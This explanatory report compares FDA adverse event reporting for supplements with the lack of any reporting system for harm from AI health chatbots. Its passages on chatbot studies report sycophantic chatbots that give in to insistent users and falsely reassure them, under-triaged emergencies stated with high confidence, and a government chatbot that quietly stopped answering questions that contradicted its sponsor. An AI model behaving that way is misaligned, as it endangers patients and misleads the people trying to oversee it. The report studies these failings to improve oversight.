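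In a more recent study, NOHARM, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco tested newer models on 100 clinical cases against a standard set by 29 physicians. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave answers with the potential for severe harm 8.9% of the time, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, 24.5% of the time, according to Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*. These rates count answers that could hurt a patient who followed them, not actual injuries. How alarming 8.9% is also depends on how doctors or search engines would do on the same cases.

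The test that drew the most attention examined triage, the judgment of how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses from ChatGPT Health. Each response had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the emergency department.

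Those 64 responses were about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version, the assistant noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences". It made no such errors in 128 other responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but missed one that was still developing.

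In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the exam format was partly to blame for the triage failures. They ran the same 60 cases on six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original format, the models under-rated 17% of the emergencies. When patients wrote naturally and the models replied in ordinary prose, the rate rose to 50%. But in every one of those errors, the model advised getting care the same day, which the four-point scale counted as "24 to 48 hours". Most of the prose answers also made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report.

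So 52% is not the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but the result is still worrying. The man in the asthma case had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and "see someone today" may be too slow for him. Advice that relies on patients checking for warning signs works only as well as they check, and the British trial gives little reason to assume they check well.

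Tests of somewhat newer models show lower error rates and large differences between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covered questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated the urgency in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time overall. They recognised emergencies well but were more often wrong about whether a mild case needed a doctor. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5, so these results may be out of date.

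An AI's good medical knowledge doesn't guarantee that its advice is usable. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Dietitian* (Dergaa, Ben Othman and colleagues, 2026) cites a nutrition study in which AI scored 84% on a knowledge test. When 30 dietitians rated AI advice for realistic cases, they found that it fully met their criteria only 7.5% to 37.6% of the time.

### Four harms, from most to least visible

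Post-market regulation depends on somebody noticing harm. Bad health guidance can cause at least four kinds of harm, some much easier to notice than others.

The most visible harm comes from taking the wrong dose or substance. It causes symptoms, a blood test can often identify the cause, and the patient may remember where the idea came from. One man who poisoned himself with bromide remembered getting the idea after asking ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots in October. None repeated the mistake, though Illingworth thought the answers left out important things.

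**A worsening mental health crisis** is visible when it ends in a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, and the chatbot conversation may still be on the person's phone. The chatbot's part is harder to establish, because the person may have been unwell before the conversation started. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's safeguards were inconsistent. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results to the same message. A chatbot's reported confidence also doesn't reliably show that its assessment is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

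People notice **needless alarm**, but few would report it as an injury. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, according to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026), and a different grade each time he uploaded the same data. His doctor and a leading cardiologist said he was quite healthy. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health sent people to a doctor unnecessarily in 65% of the mildest cases, though never to an emergency department. The harm to each person is small, but it affects many people. Chen and colleagues needed thousands of appointments to detect the rise in testing at one hospital, and no patient there could have known that their own test was an extra one.

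**False reassurance that delays care** is the least visible harm. If a chatbot tells someone that a symptom is harmless and it turns out to be cancer, the patient may never connect the late diagnosis to the chatbot's advice, as DeVerna and colleagues point out. In the British trial, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Outside the trial, the second person would have had no way of knowing that the first got better advice.

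False reassurance also distorts the surveys. People whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured will probably call it helpful until they get worse, so the near-unanimous approval in the Pew survey is weak evidence of safety. Better evidence would have to come from tracking what people do after they get an answer, but the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on chatbots and symptoms relies mostly on what people say they do or intend to do.

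### Why outsiders struggle to test these products

If the worst harms are hard to see, regulators might rely on independent researchers to test the products instead. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether chatbots give different health answers to different kinds of people, and whether they tell users what they want to hear. They invented users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into conversations. They couldn't test the chatbots reliably, and their paper, *Testing the Black Box*, explains why.

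Chatbots gave stable answers to simple factual questions, which hid their tendency to give in to insistent users. A chatbot may answer a question about chest pain correctly, then give in when the user keeps insisting that the pain is nothing. Testing for this takes long conversations, which are harder to grade because an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still reassure someone too much. Using another AI model as the grader is cheaper, but that model may have the same bias toward agreeable answers.

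The researchers also could not tell what information the chatbots had about their invented users. Companies do not disclose whether an answer depends on the user's location, cookies, subscription or earlier conversations, and testers cannot always reset a session. If two users get different advice, the cause might be deliberate personalisation or chance. Terms of service, limits on the number of questions and software that blocks automated visitors all hinder large-scale testing. Researchers can send questions through the interface that companies provide for programmers, but the answers may differ from what the public sees.

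Researchers sometimes cannot get access to the product they want to test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who work in Australia, could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it there, so they had to compare their six models with results that Ramaswamy's team had released.

Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that no reliable framework exists for independently testing how these products behave in ordinary use. Outside testing can still be useful. Ramaswamy's team collected 960 responses from ChatGPT Health and found specific faults that OpenAI could fix. But the team used single questions with a fixed choice of answers, and outsiders are much less able to study the long, personal conversations in which false reassurance is likely to develop. The researchers want companies to disclose what personal information affects health answers, label each version, and let approved teams test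 at scale without risking a ban or a lawsuit. Legal rights may not be enough to secure these changes. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but DeVerna and colleagues say compliance has fallen well short.

Companies can also change a chatbot without telling anyone, so a fault that researchers document one week may be gone the next, and a new one may have appeared. One example is the US government's own chatbot, America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026 with a promise to answer only from official sources. According to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), the White House developed the site with help from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On the day of the launch, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the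 country".

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. The chatbot had already begun to change by then. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it contradicted President Trump at launch on subjects such as the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering some political questions. There is no sign that its health answers changed too, but an outsider could find out only by asking all 37 questions again.

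## How does adverse event reporting work for supplements, and what does it miss?

The FDA relies mostly on reports of harm to find out that a supplement is dangerous. Since December 2007, the Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act of 2006 has required companies to pass on reports of serious harm to the agency. The FDA now hears about more cases than it used to, but most estimates suggest it still misses the great majority.

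### From a sick customer to the FDA

Suppose a woman takes a weight-loss capsule for six weeks, then turns yellow and spends three nights in hospital with an inflamed liver. Neither she nor her doctor has to report the capsules. If they suspect the capsules were the cause, they can report to the FDA through an online portal, which FDA's *How to Report a Problem with Dietary Supplements* (2025) describes. She can also contact the company at the address or phone number on the label.

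The manufacturer, packer or distributor named on the label must then decide whether the event was serious. Under the U.S. Code, an event is serious if it results in death, a threat to life, a hospital admission, a persistent or significant disability, or a birth defect, or if it requires medical or surgical treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The woman's hospital stay qualifies. A headache or an upset stomach usually doesn't, though the company may report it anyway.

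A company should forward reports of serious reactions without waiting for proof. In its 2006 report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions wrote that a company must forward a report from a customer who believes she had a serious reaction, even if she did not see a doctor. The FDA asks for at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable person who made the report, the company's contact details, a suspect supplement, and a serious or fatal outcome.

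The firm has 15 business days after it hears from her to send the report, with a copy of the label. If it receives new medical information within a year, such as the result of a liver biopsy, it has another 15 business days to send that. The statute sets the deadline only for reports that reach the firm through the contact details on the label. For other reports, the FDA recommends the same timing, according to Nutraceuticals World's *FDA Issues AER Guidance* (2009).

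The firm must keep records of every complaint of harm, even mild ones, for six years, and FDA inspectors can ask to see them. Sending a report is not an admission that the product caused the harm, and the firm can attach a statement denying that it did. Without that protection, the firm's lawyers might advise it to learn as little as possible about its customers' illnesses.

People can still sue despite this protection. When buyers of Hydroxycut, a weight-loss supplement linked to serious liver damage, sued, they cited the FDA's request for a recall, which was based on adverse event reports. In 2011 the Supreme Court also let investors sue a drug company partly for failing to disclose such reports. FDA officials told GAO that lawsuits like these had made supplement firms more careful to report, because they showed the risk of not reporting.

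When the woman's report reaches the FDA, staff code her symptoms with a standard medical vocabulary and record the product, her age and sex, and the outcome. They also record anything else she was taking, marking each product as "suspect" or "concomitant". Medical officers then judge how likely the capsules are to have caused her symptoms, and analysts look for similar reports.

### The complaints that Metabolife kept

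Congress passed the law largely because of ephedra, the weight-loss herb that the FDA banned in 2004. Metabolife International sold one of the most popular ephedra products, Metabolife 356, and had told the FDA that no customer had notified it of a serious adverse event. In 2002, during a criminal investigation, the company handed over its customer call records. GAO examined the records for testimony to Congress in July 2003 and found 14,684 complaints of adverse events, including 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths.

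The call records contained too little detail to prove that ephedra had caused any particular heart attack. But they described the same kinds of harm as the reports the FDA already had, and with them the agency would have known much earlier that the problem was widespread. Lying to the FDA was a crime, but the law did not require supplement companies to disclose the complaints they received. The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions later observed that the FDA had previously lacked access to a significant number of the ephedra reports.

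Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois proposed mandatory reporting in March 2003. In 2004 he tried to add a version to a defence bill that would have barred stimulant supplements from military bases unless their makers reported serious harm. That attempt led to two years of negotiation with Orrin Hatch and Tom Harkin, the industry's main allies in the Senate. The resulting bill passed the Senate by unanimous consent in December 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 109-462)*.

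By then the industry had come to support the idea conditionally. The Natural Products Association's *Adverse Event Reporting Law* lists the trade group's conditions for supporting the bill, including that it cover only serious events, exempt retailers and override state reporting laws. Congress met these conditions. The committee also wanted to leave out mild events because a large number of minor complaints would cost a great deal and might give the FDA little useful information.

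That is a reasonable worry, but requiring firms to report only serious events can hide the early stages of a problem. Liver damage often starts with tiredness and nausea, and a company might receive dozens of such complaints before anyone goes to hospital. In 2009, GAO recommended that firms report mild and moderate events too. Under present law, the FDA may find records of these events if it inspects a firm, but many firms go uninspected. Between January and September 2012, it inspected 410 supplement firms, at least 18% of those on its list and more than three times as many as in all of 2008.

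### How many cases never arrive?

The best-known estimate of under-reporting predates the 2006 law. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Event Reporting For Dietary Supplements* (2001) cited an FDA-commissioned study, which estimated that the agency received reports of less than 1% of adverse events. The inspectors thought that many people assumed supplements were safe, took them without telling a doctor, and did not know that the FDA regulated them.

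The reports that the FDA did receive often lacked the information it needed to use them. In the records for 1994 to 1999, the inspectors found that the FDA could not establish the ingredients of 32% of the products mentioned and had no label for 77%. When it asked for a patient's medical records, it failed to get them 58% of the time. Manufacturers had sent it fewer than ten reports directly. The inspectors could document only 32 safety actions in six and a half years that began with the reporting system. In one, the FDA traced reports of illness to plantain products contaminated with *Digitalis lanata*, a plant that can cause heart attacks.

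Three trade associations strongly criticised the inspectors' findings, complaining that the inspectors had not examined how the FDA ran the system internally and had judged a food-safety system by the standards of drug regulation. The industry has also objected to the "less than 1%" figure, with some justification. The figure is an estimate from when reporting was voluntary for companies, and it covers all adverse events, however slight. If the FDA missed almost every upset stomach but heard about most cases of liver failure, the overall rate would still be tiny even though the system was working fairly well. The FDA, however, called the inspectors' findings a fair assessment of the challenges it faced.

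Reporting rose once the law took effect. Companies sent 689 mandatory reports in 2008 and 2,040 in 2011, while voluntary reports stayed at about 460 a year. GAO counted 6,307 reports over those four years. Of these, 1,836 mentioned a hospital stay and 92 mentioned a death.

To see what the FDA might be missing, GAO compared its reports with calls to the country's poison centres, which give free medical advice by phone. The centres took 145,775 calls about supplements between 2008 and 2010. GAO counted only the 4,863 cases in which someone had taken the product as directed and reacted badly, compared with 3,827 reports to the FDA. GAO could not tell how many cases appeared in both sets, or how many of the poison-centre cases were serious. Even if every FDA report matched a poison-centre case, more than 1,000 of the centres' cases would have been missing from the FDA's files.

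The FDA wanted the poison-centre data, but it and the centres' association could not agree on a price. The association quoted about $800,000 for four years of data, discounted from almost $76 million. The FDA's 2011 budget for processing and monitoring supplement reports, excluding some staff costs, was nearly $400,000.

Timbo and colleagues (2018), a team at the FDA, counted 15,430 supplement reports over a longer period, from 2004 to 2013, and estimated that about 2% of adverse events were reported. If that is right, supplements were associated with roughly 770,000 adverse events over the decade, or 77,000 a year. That 2% rate is at least double the inspector general's estimate, but companies had to report serious cases for six of those years, so one might have hoped for a larger improvement.

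Geller and colleagues (2015), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, avoided the problem of under-reporting by using records from 63 emergency departments chosen to represent the whole country. They found 3,667 visits between 2004 and 2013 that the treating clinician had blamed on a supplement. From these, they estimated that supplements led to about 23,000 emergency visits and 2,150 hospital admissions a year nationally. The FDA's 15,430 reports over the same decade average about 1,500 a year. Even if every report had involved an emergency visit, the agency would have heard about only 7% of those visits.

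The emergency visits are not all evidence of dangerous ingredients. About a fifth involved children who had got into a bottle, and many of the older patients had choked on a pill or struggled to swallow it. Safer caps or smaller tablets would help these people more than a database would. But the method also misses many cases, because it leaves out people who went to a family doctor or stayed at home, and patients whose doctors never asked about supplements.

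The FDA may receive reports of a larger share of the most serious cases. GAO's 1,836 reports of hospital stays average about 460 a year, roughly a fifth of the annual admissions that Geller and colleagues estimated. The comparison is rough because the two sources may not count the same kinds of case, but it suggests that the 2% figure understates how well the system detects harm that puts people in hospital. Even so, missing four in five admissions is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to substitute for premarket approval.

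Schmitz and colleagues (2020) analysed 41,121 adverse event reports held on behalf of supplement companies and classed only 203, about 0.5%, as serious. This is good evidence that most people who complain to a supplement company have a minor problem. But the reports don't include people who fell seriously ill and never contacted the company, so the finding doesn't contradict the estimates of under-reporting.

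According to GAO's figures, about nine in ten of the reports the FDA received from 2008 to 2011 described something serious, mainly because companies only have to send serious ones. Supplements therefore look alarming in the FDA's files and almost harmless in companies' own, but the percentage of serious reports in either set doesn't measure how dangerous supplements are.

Some supplements lack the contact details customers need to report harm to the company. In 2012 the inspector general's office examined 127 weight-loss and immune-support supplements and found that 20% lacked these details. The office picked the products by judgment, so the figure may not hold for supplements in general.

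Harms that appear soon after someone takes a supplement are also more likely to be reported. People readily connect a racing heart with an energy capsule they took an hour ago, but they are much less likely to connect kidney damage with a herb they have taken every morning for three years, and their doctors may not think of it either. More deadlines for companies do little to fix this, because companies can only forward the reports they receive.

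### How a signal is found

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a product may cause a harm and deserves investigation. Sometimes the pattern is obvious, as it was in March 2008, when officials in Florida, Georgia and Tennessee began to receive reports of muscle cramps, joint pain and hair loss in people who had taken Total Body Formula or Total Body Mega Formula. Few illnesses produce that combination of symptoms. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then searched national poison-centre data for similar cases in other states.

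It is harder to notice when a product causes an illness that people also get for other reasons. Analysts of drug and supplement reports often use a statistic called the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of one product's reports that mention a particular harm with the share for all other products:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

In the formula, *a* is the number of reports about the product that mention the harm, and *b* is the number that don't. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other products in the database combined. The table shows an example with invented numbers for an imaginary supplement called Slimleaf.

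| | Reports that mention liver injury | Reports that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slimleaf | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| All other supplements | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Liver injury appears in 8 of Slimleaf's 40 reports, or 20%, and in 100 of the other 2,000, or 5%. The PRR is 20 ÷ 5 = 4, meaning that liver injury makes up four times as large a share of the reports about Slimleaf as of the reports about other supplements. Slimleaf easily meets a common rule of thumb for looking more closely, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a statistical test suggesting that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

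This does not mean that Slimleaf quadruples the risk of liver injury. Suppose a television programme links Slimleaf to liver disease, and 20 more customers report liver trouble. Liver injury would then make up 28 of Slimleaf's 60 reports, and the PRR would rise above 9, though the capsules would be no more dangerous. The ratio can also hide a real problem. If a scandal over another supplement added 500 liver reports to the database, liver injury would make up 600 of the other products' 2,500 reports, or 24%. Slimleaf's PRR would fall below 1, and its eight cases would no longer stand out. A product that doubled the risk of every kind of harm might have a PRR of about 1 for all of them, because the statistic compares shares of reports, not the number of people hurt.

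The PRR is even less reliable when a product has few reports. If a product had just three reports and one mentioned liver injury, that single patient would give it a PRR of nearly 7. GAO found that most products named in mandatory supplement reports from 2008 to 2011 appeared in about one report each. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA received more than 1.8 million reports about prescription drugs and 3,827 about supplements. FDA officials told GAO that the small number of reports was their greatest difficulty in spotting supplement dangers.

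To estimate how often Slimleaf harms people, the FDA would need to know how many people take it. Eight cases among 10,000 users would be one in 1,250, while eight among a million would be one in 125,000. The FDA would also need to know how many cases went unreported. If the eight were 2% of the total, there would be 400 cases, which is one in 25 of the smaller group or one in 2,500 of the larger. It would then have to subtract the people who would have had liver trouble anyway.

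The FDA has no count of how many people take each supplement. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted in 2001 that the agency had no way to track this, and the FDA still has no complete list of the supplements on sale. FDA's *README File for the Data Extract from the Human Foods Complaint System* (2026), the guide to its public data, warns that reports cannot be used to estimate how often an adverse event occurs or how risky a product is.

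The FDA therefore has to investigate a signal before it can do much else about it. Medical officers look at what else the patient was taking, any earlier illness, and whether the symptoms began after the first dose. They may search for published studies or have the product tested. But the reports often lack details they need. The patient's age was missing from about a third of the reports in GAO's audit. More than 80% of the reports involved products that combined several types of ingredient or fitted none of the FDA's categories, and little research exists on how such combinations behave in the body. FDA officials told GAO that most reports neither start nor support any action, because they contain too little information to show what caused the illness.

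GAO suggested that the FDA could still make more use of the reports by telling the public about possible dangers. The agency has to do this for drugs, and publishes a list of potential signals every quarter, as FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains. In 2013, GAO found no equivalent requirement for supplements. Early publication would warn some people in time, but it would also hurt sales of products that later turned out to be harmless. Such false alarms could be common because there are so few reports per product.

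### One database for everything

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases. Together, those databases handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years, and says AEMS will publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. At launch the platform covered drugs, vaccines and other biological products, cosmetics and animal food.

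Supplement reports were due to follow by the end of May, moving to AEMS from the Human Foods Complaint System, which also holds complaints about ordinary food. It is unclear whether they have moved. The FDA describes the older database as the one that receives supplement reports, and its introduction to the AEMS public dashboard refers to reports on "many drug and biologic products" without mentioning supplements. Elsewhere the FDA says it built AEMS to bring together reports on all the products it regulates, including food, but this statement of purpose does not confirm that the supplement reports have been transferred.

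The move would help people looking for dangerous supplements. The public supplement files that the FDA documented in February 2026 stopped at the end of September 2025, so they would not have shown a cluster of illnesses that began in October. A shared platform could also make it easier to notice that a supplement and a medicine are causing the same unusual injury, which may happen when a manufacturer has secretly put a drug in the supplement.

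But faster publication will not bring in the missing cases. AEMS leaves companies' reporting duties unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), and patients and doctors can still choose whether to report. The law firm expects consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers to search the data more often, and warns its clients that people may misread what they find. They could, because AEMS contains duplicates and unverified claims and, like the older databases, doesn't show how many people use each product. A popular multivitamin could easily have more reports than a rare and dangerous herb because millions more people take it.

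## Could harm from AI health guidance be reported in the same way?

The man who poisoned himself with bromide is a good test case, because harm from a chatbot is rarely easier to detect than his was. He was 60, with no history of physical or mental illness, and came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He told staff that he took no medicines or supplements. A blood test showed too much chloride, but his other results did not fit. With help from poison control specialists, the doctors worked out that the test was probably registering bromide as chloride. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

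When he was well enough to explain, the patient said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice was about cutting sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. For three months he had used sodium bromide, bought online, instead of salt, after reading in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. His doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), add in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT's answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

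### A supplement report for the bromide case

The table lists the main items in a supplement report and what the doctors could have entered for this patient, with ChatGPT as the suspect product.

| Item | The bromide case |
|---|---|
| Patient | Man aged 60, previously healthy |
| Person reporting | The doctors who treated him |
| Company | OpenAI |
| Harm | Paranoia, hallucinations, insomnia, unsteadiness and acne; a blood test confirmed bromide poisoning |
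| Serious outcome | Three weeks in hospital |
| Other things he was taking | Sodium bromide for three months, with a very restrictive vegetarian diet |
| Suspect product | ChatGPT, apparently version 3.5 or 4.0 |
| Date of use | Empty |
| Copy of the label (here, the answer he read) | Empty |
| Directions and warnings (here, his question and any caution in the reply) | Empty |

This would meet the FDA's minimum for a supplement report, but the entries an investigator would most need are empty. With a supplement, the investigator can read the label and test another bottle. The doctors tried the nearest equivalent by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

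That makes the man's account more plausible but does not confirm it. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has already typed, and the doctors did not have his conversation. They wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what he had read. The evidence also disappears as companies replace their models. Current chatbots did not repeat the mistake when Illingworth tried them, so someone testing them today would find no sign of it.

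The form is also poorly suited to cases involving two products. Sodium bromide caused the poisoning, so an analyst would naturally list it as the suspect product and might mention ChatGPT only in the notes. The report would not mention ChatGPT at all if the patient had not disclosed using it.

### Who knows about the advice, and who knows about the injury

A supplement maker doesn't know how customers use its capsules or what happens to their health afterward unless somebody calls. An AI company usually has the whole conversation but rarely learns the outcome. The patient's doctors, who know the outcome, don't see the conversation.

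Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask an assistant how to replace table salt, and 200 of the answers suggest bromide without a warning. Five people buy some, two of them end up in hospital, and one tells a doctor about the chatbot. The company can find the 10,000 questions and the 200 bad answers in its logs. The hospitals know about two poisonings and can connect only one to a chatbot, and nobody has a count of the five people who took the advice.

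This makes harm easier to detect than it is with supplements. If the one doctor's report reaches the company, its staff can search for similar answers, correct the fault and warn the other users. A supplement maker with one complaint can do little more than wait for a second. The AI company could also search for users who return and describe new symptoms after following its advice. AI developers already use automated tools to estimate how many conversations involve a crisis, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), though the researchers warn that these tools are imperfect.

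The FDA can't calculate a rate of harm from supplement reports because it doesn't know how many people use each product. An AI company could also use its logs to count how many people received a particular kind of answer, but that count would include people who didn't act on it. If the company gave 200 such answers and only five people followed the advice, a rate based on all 200 would make the advice look safer than it was for those five.

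Investigators usually struggle to show that a supplement caused an illness. In the bromide case, a blood test established that bromide had made the man ill, but it was unclear whether the chatbot's answer led him to take it. His transcript would show what ChatGPT told him and whether it warned him, but not whether he would have tried bromide anyway, since he had already decided to experiment.

Records of what a chatbot said can be linked to records of the care that followed. In the Chinese hospital trial, Chen and colleagues could compare chatbot logs from before 998 visits with the tests and prescriptions that followed, because patients reached the chatbot through the hospital's booking system. A general assistant has no such link, though a company whose users connect their medical records, as they can in ChatGPT Health, might sometimes see a later diagnosis.

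### The argument that these harms are invisible

DeVerna and colleagues think the defining risk of AI health information is that advice is separated from its outcome. They argue that when other kinds of health guidance cause harm, a record usually survives. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, a harmful drug produces an adverse event report, and a misleading advertisement remains available for a regulator to read. Only the user and the company can see a chatbot's answer, and if the model runs on the user's own computer, the company can't see it either.

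Their other reason is that a confident, well-written answer doesn't look like a fault, so users have no cause to complain about it. People with little access to health care depend on chatbots more than most and see doctors less often, so errors that affect them may be the last to be discovered.

The most dramatic cases reach the public through journalists, lawyers and doctors, but these sources give a distorted picture. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examined entries about chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incidents Monitor, a database that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) builds from news reports. Most of these entries concerned actual self-harm, lawsuits that followed it, or general stories about chatbots giving bad responses. A delayed cancer diagnosis is unlikely to become news, so a database built from news reports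 will seldom contain one.

DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a legal right to their own health conversations, so that they can show a doctor the chatbot's responses. They also propose a system to collect and investigate harmful exchanges, as regulators do with adverse medical events, and say companies should contribute the exchanges they flag internally. Because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm, they say independent researchers should also have continuing access to the products in use.

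Beyond reporting, they also want AI companies to treat health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and to answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. They want lawmakers to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. Liability would encourage companies to prevent harm, but it might also discourage them from recording it, so a reporting law would need to protect honest reports.

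Users' right to their own conversations would cost the least and help immediately. It would have filled most of the gaps in the bromide report. Many users can already scroll back through their chats, but a patient who is hallucinating can't be expected to, and a relative or doctor may not have the password.

### The California proposal

The most developed American proposal covers AI in general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends that governments collect reports of harm from AI as they already do for vaccines, aircraft and cyberattacks. Its main argument is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose technology will hurt people. A reporting system can pick up dangers that nobody thought to test for before release. For example, few testers in 2023 would have thought to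 ask about replacing chloride.

One proposal is to start with a narrow definition of reportable harm, which officials could widen as they learn from the reports. Developers would have to report such harm, and users could report it voluntarily. The government would pass each report to an agency with the right expertise and powers, which for bad health advice might be the FDA or a state health department. That agency might be able to act under existing law, without waiting for a statute about AI.

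Bommasani and colleagues also count low cost as an advantage, because officials mostly wait for reports to arrive. But the FDA waits for reports about supplements too, and it misses most of the harm. The California group acknowledges that people under-report even when the law requires them to report, and concludes that such systems work best when those who report share an interest in fixing the problem. It cites NASA's confidential system for aviation safety reports. Pilots have an obvious interest in safe aircraft, but an AI company that reports a poisoning may mainly expect bad publicity and a lawsuit.

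One of their suggestions is that a developer might be excused from some mandatory reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This would suit health guidance poorly, because after the British trial, good test results look like a weak reason to stop collecting reports.

### What the law already requires

A general AI assistant that is neither a medical device nor a supplement falls outside American reporting rules for those products. In August 2026, DeVerna and colleagues wrote that no rules equivalent to patients' access rights or adverse event reporting covered AI-generated health content. Some newer AI laws require incident reports, but they mostly address other dangers.

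**The European Union** comes closest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The company must describe the chain of events, the model involved, and the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, all of which are missing from the bromide report.

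Companies that sign the voluntary code also agree to look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A signatory would therefore be expected to notice a published case like the bromide poisoning. But doctors have no duty to tell the company about a case, and most never write one up for a journal. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) mentions public health and mental health, but its list of specified risks begins with weapons, loss of control over models and cyberattacks. A company could focus its monitoring on those risks and pay little attention to wrong doses.

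The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this duty broadly. An illness that puts someone in hospital counts as serious harm, even if the AI system contributed only indirectly, for example by rating a patient as low-risk so that a doctor missed a disease. The company must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect an investigation. A similar rule for chatbots would stop companies from destroying evidence by updating the chatbot before they report the harm.

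This second duty will not apply to most chatbots, however. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but only if their makers intend them for that purpose. A chatbot sold as a medical device could be high-risk, but its maker would report injuries under device law and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The text of the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also delays the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the same dates.

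California adopted much narrower incident reporting than Bommasani and colleagues had proposed. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. These include events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. One man's hospitalization for bromide poisoning falls far below that threshold. Thousands of delayed diagnoses wouldn't count either, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

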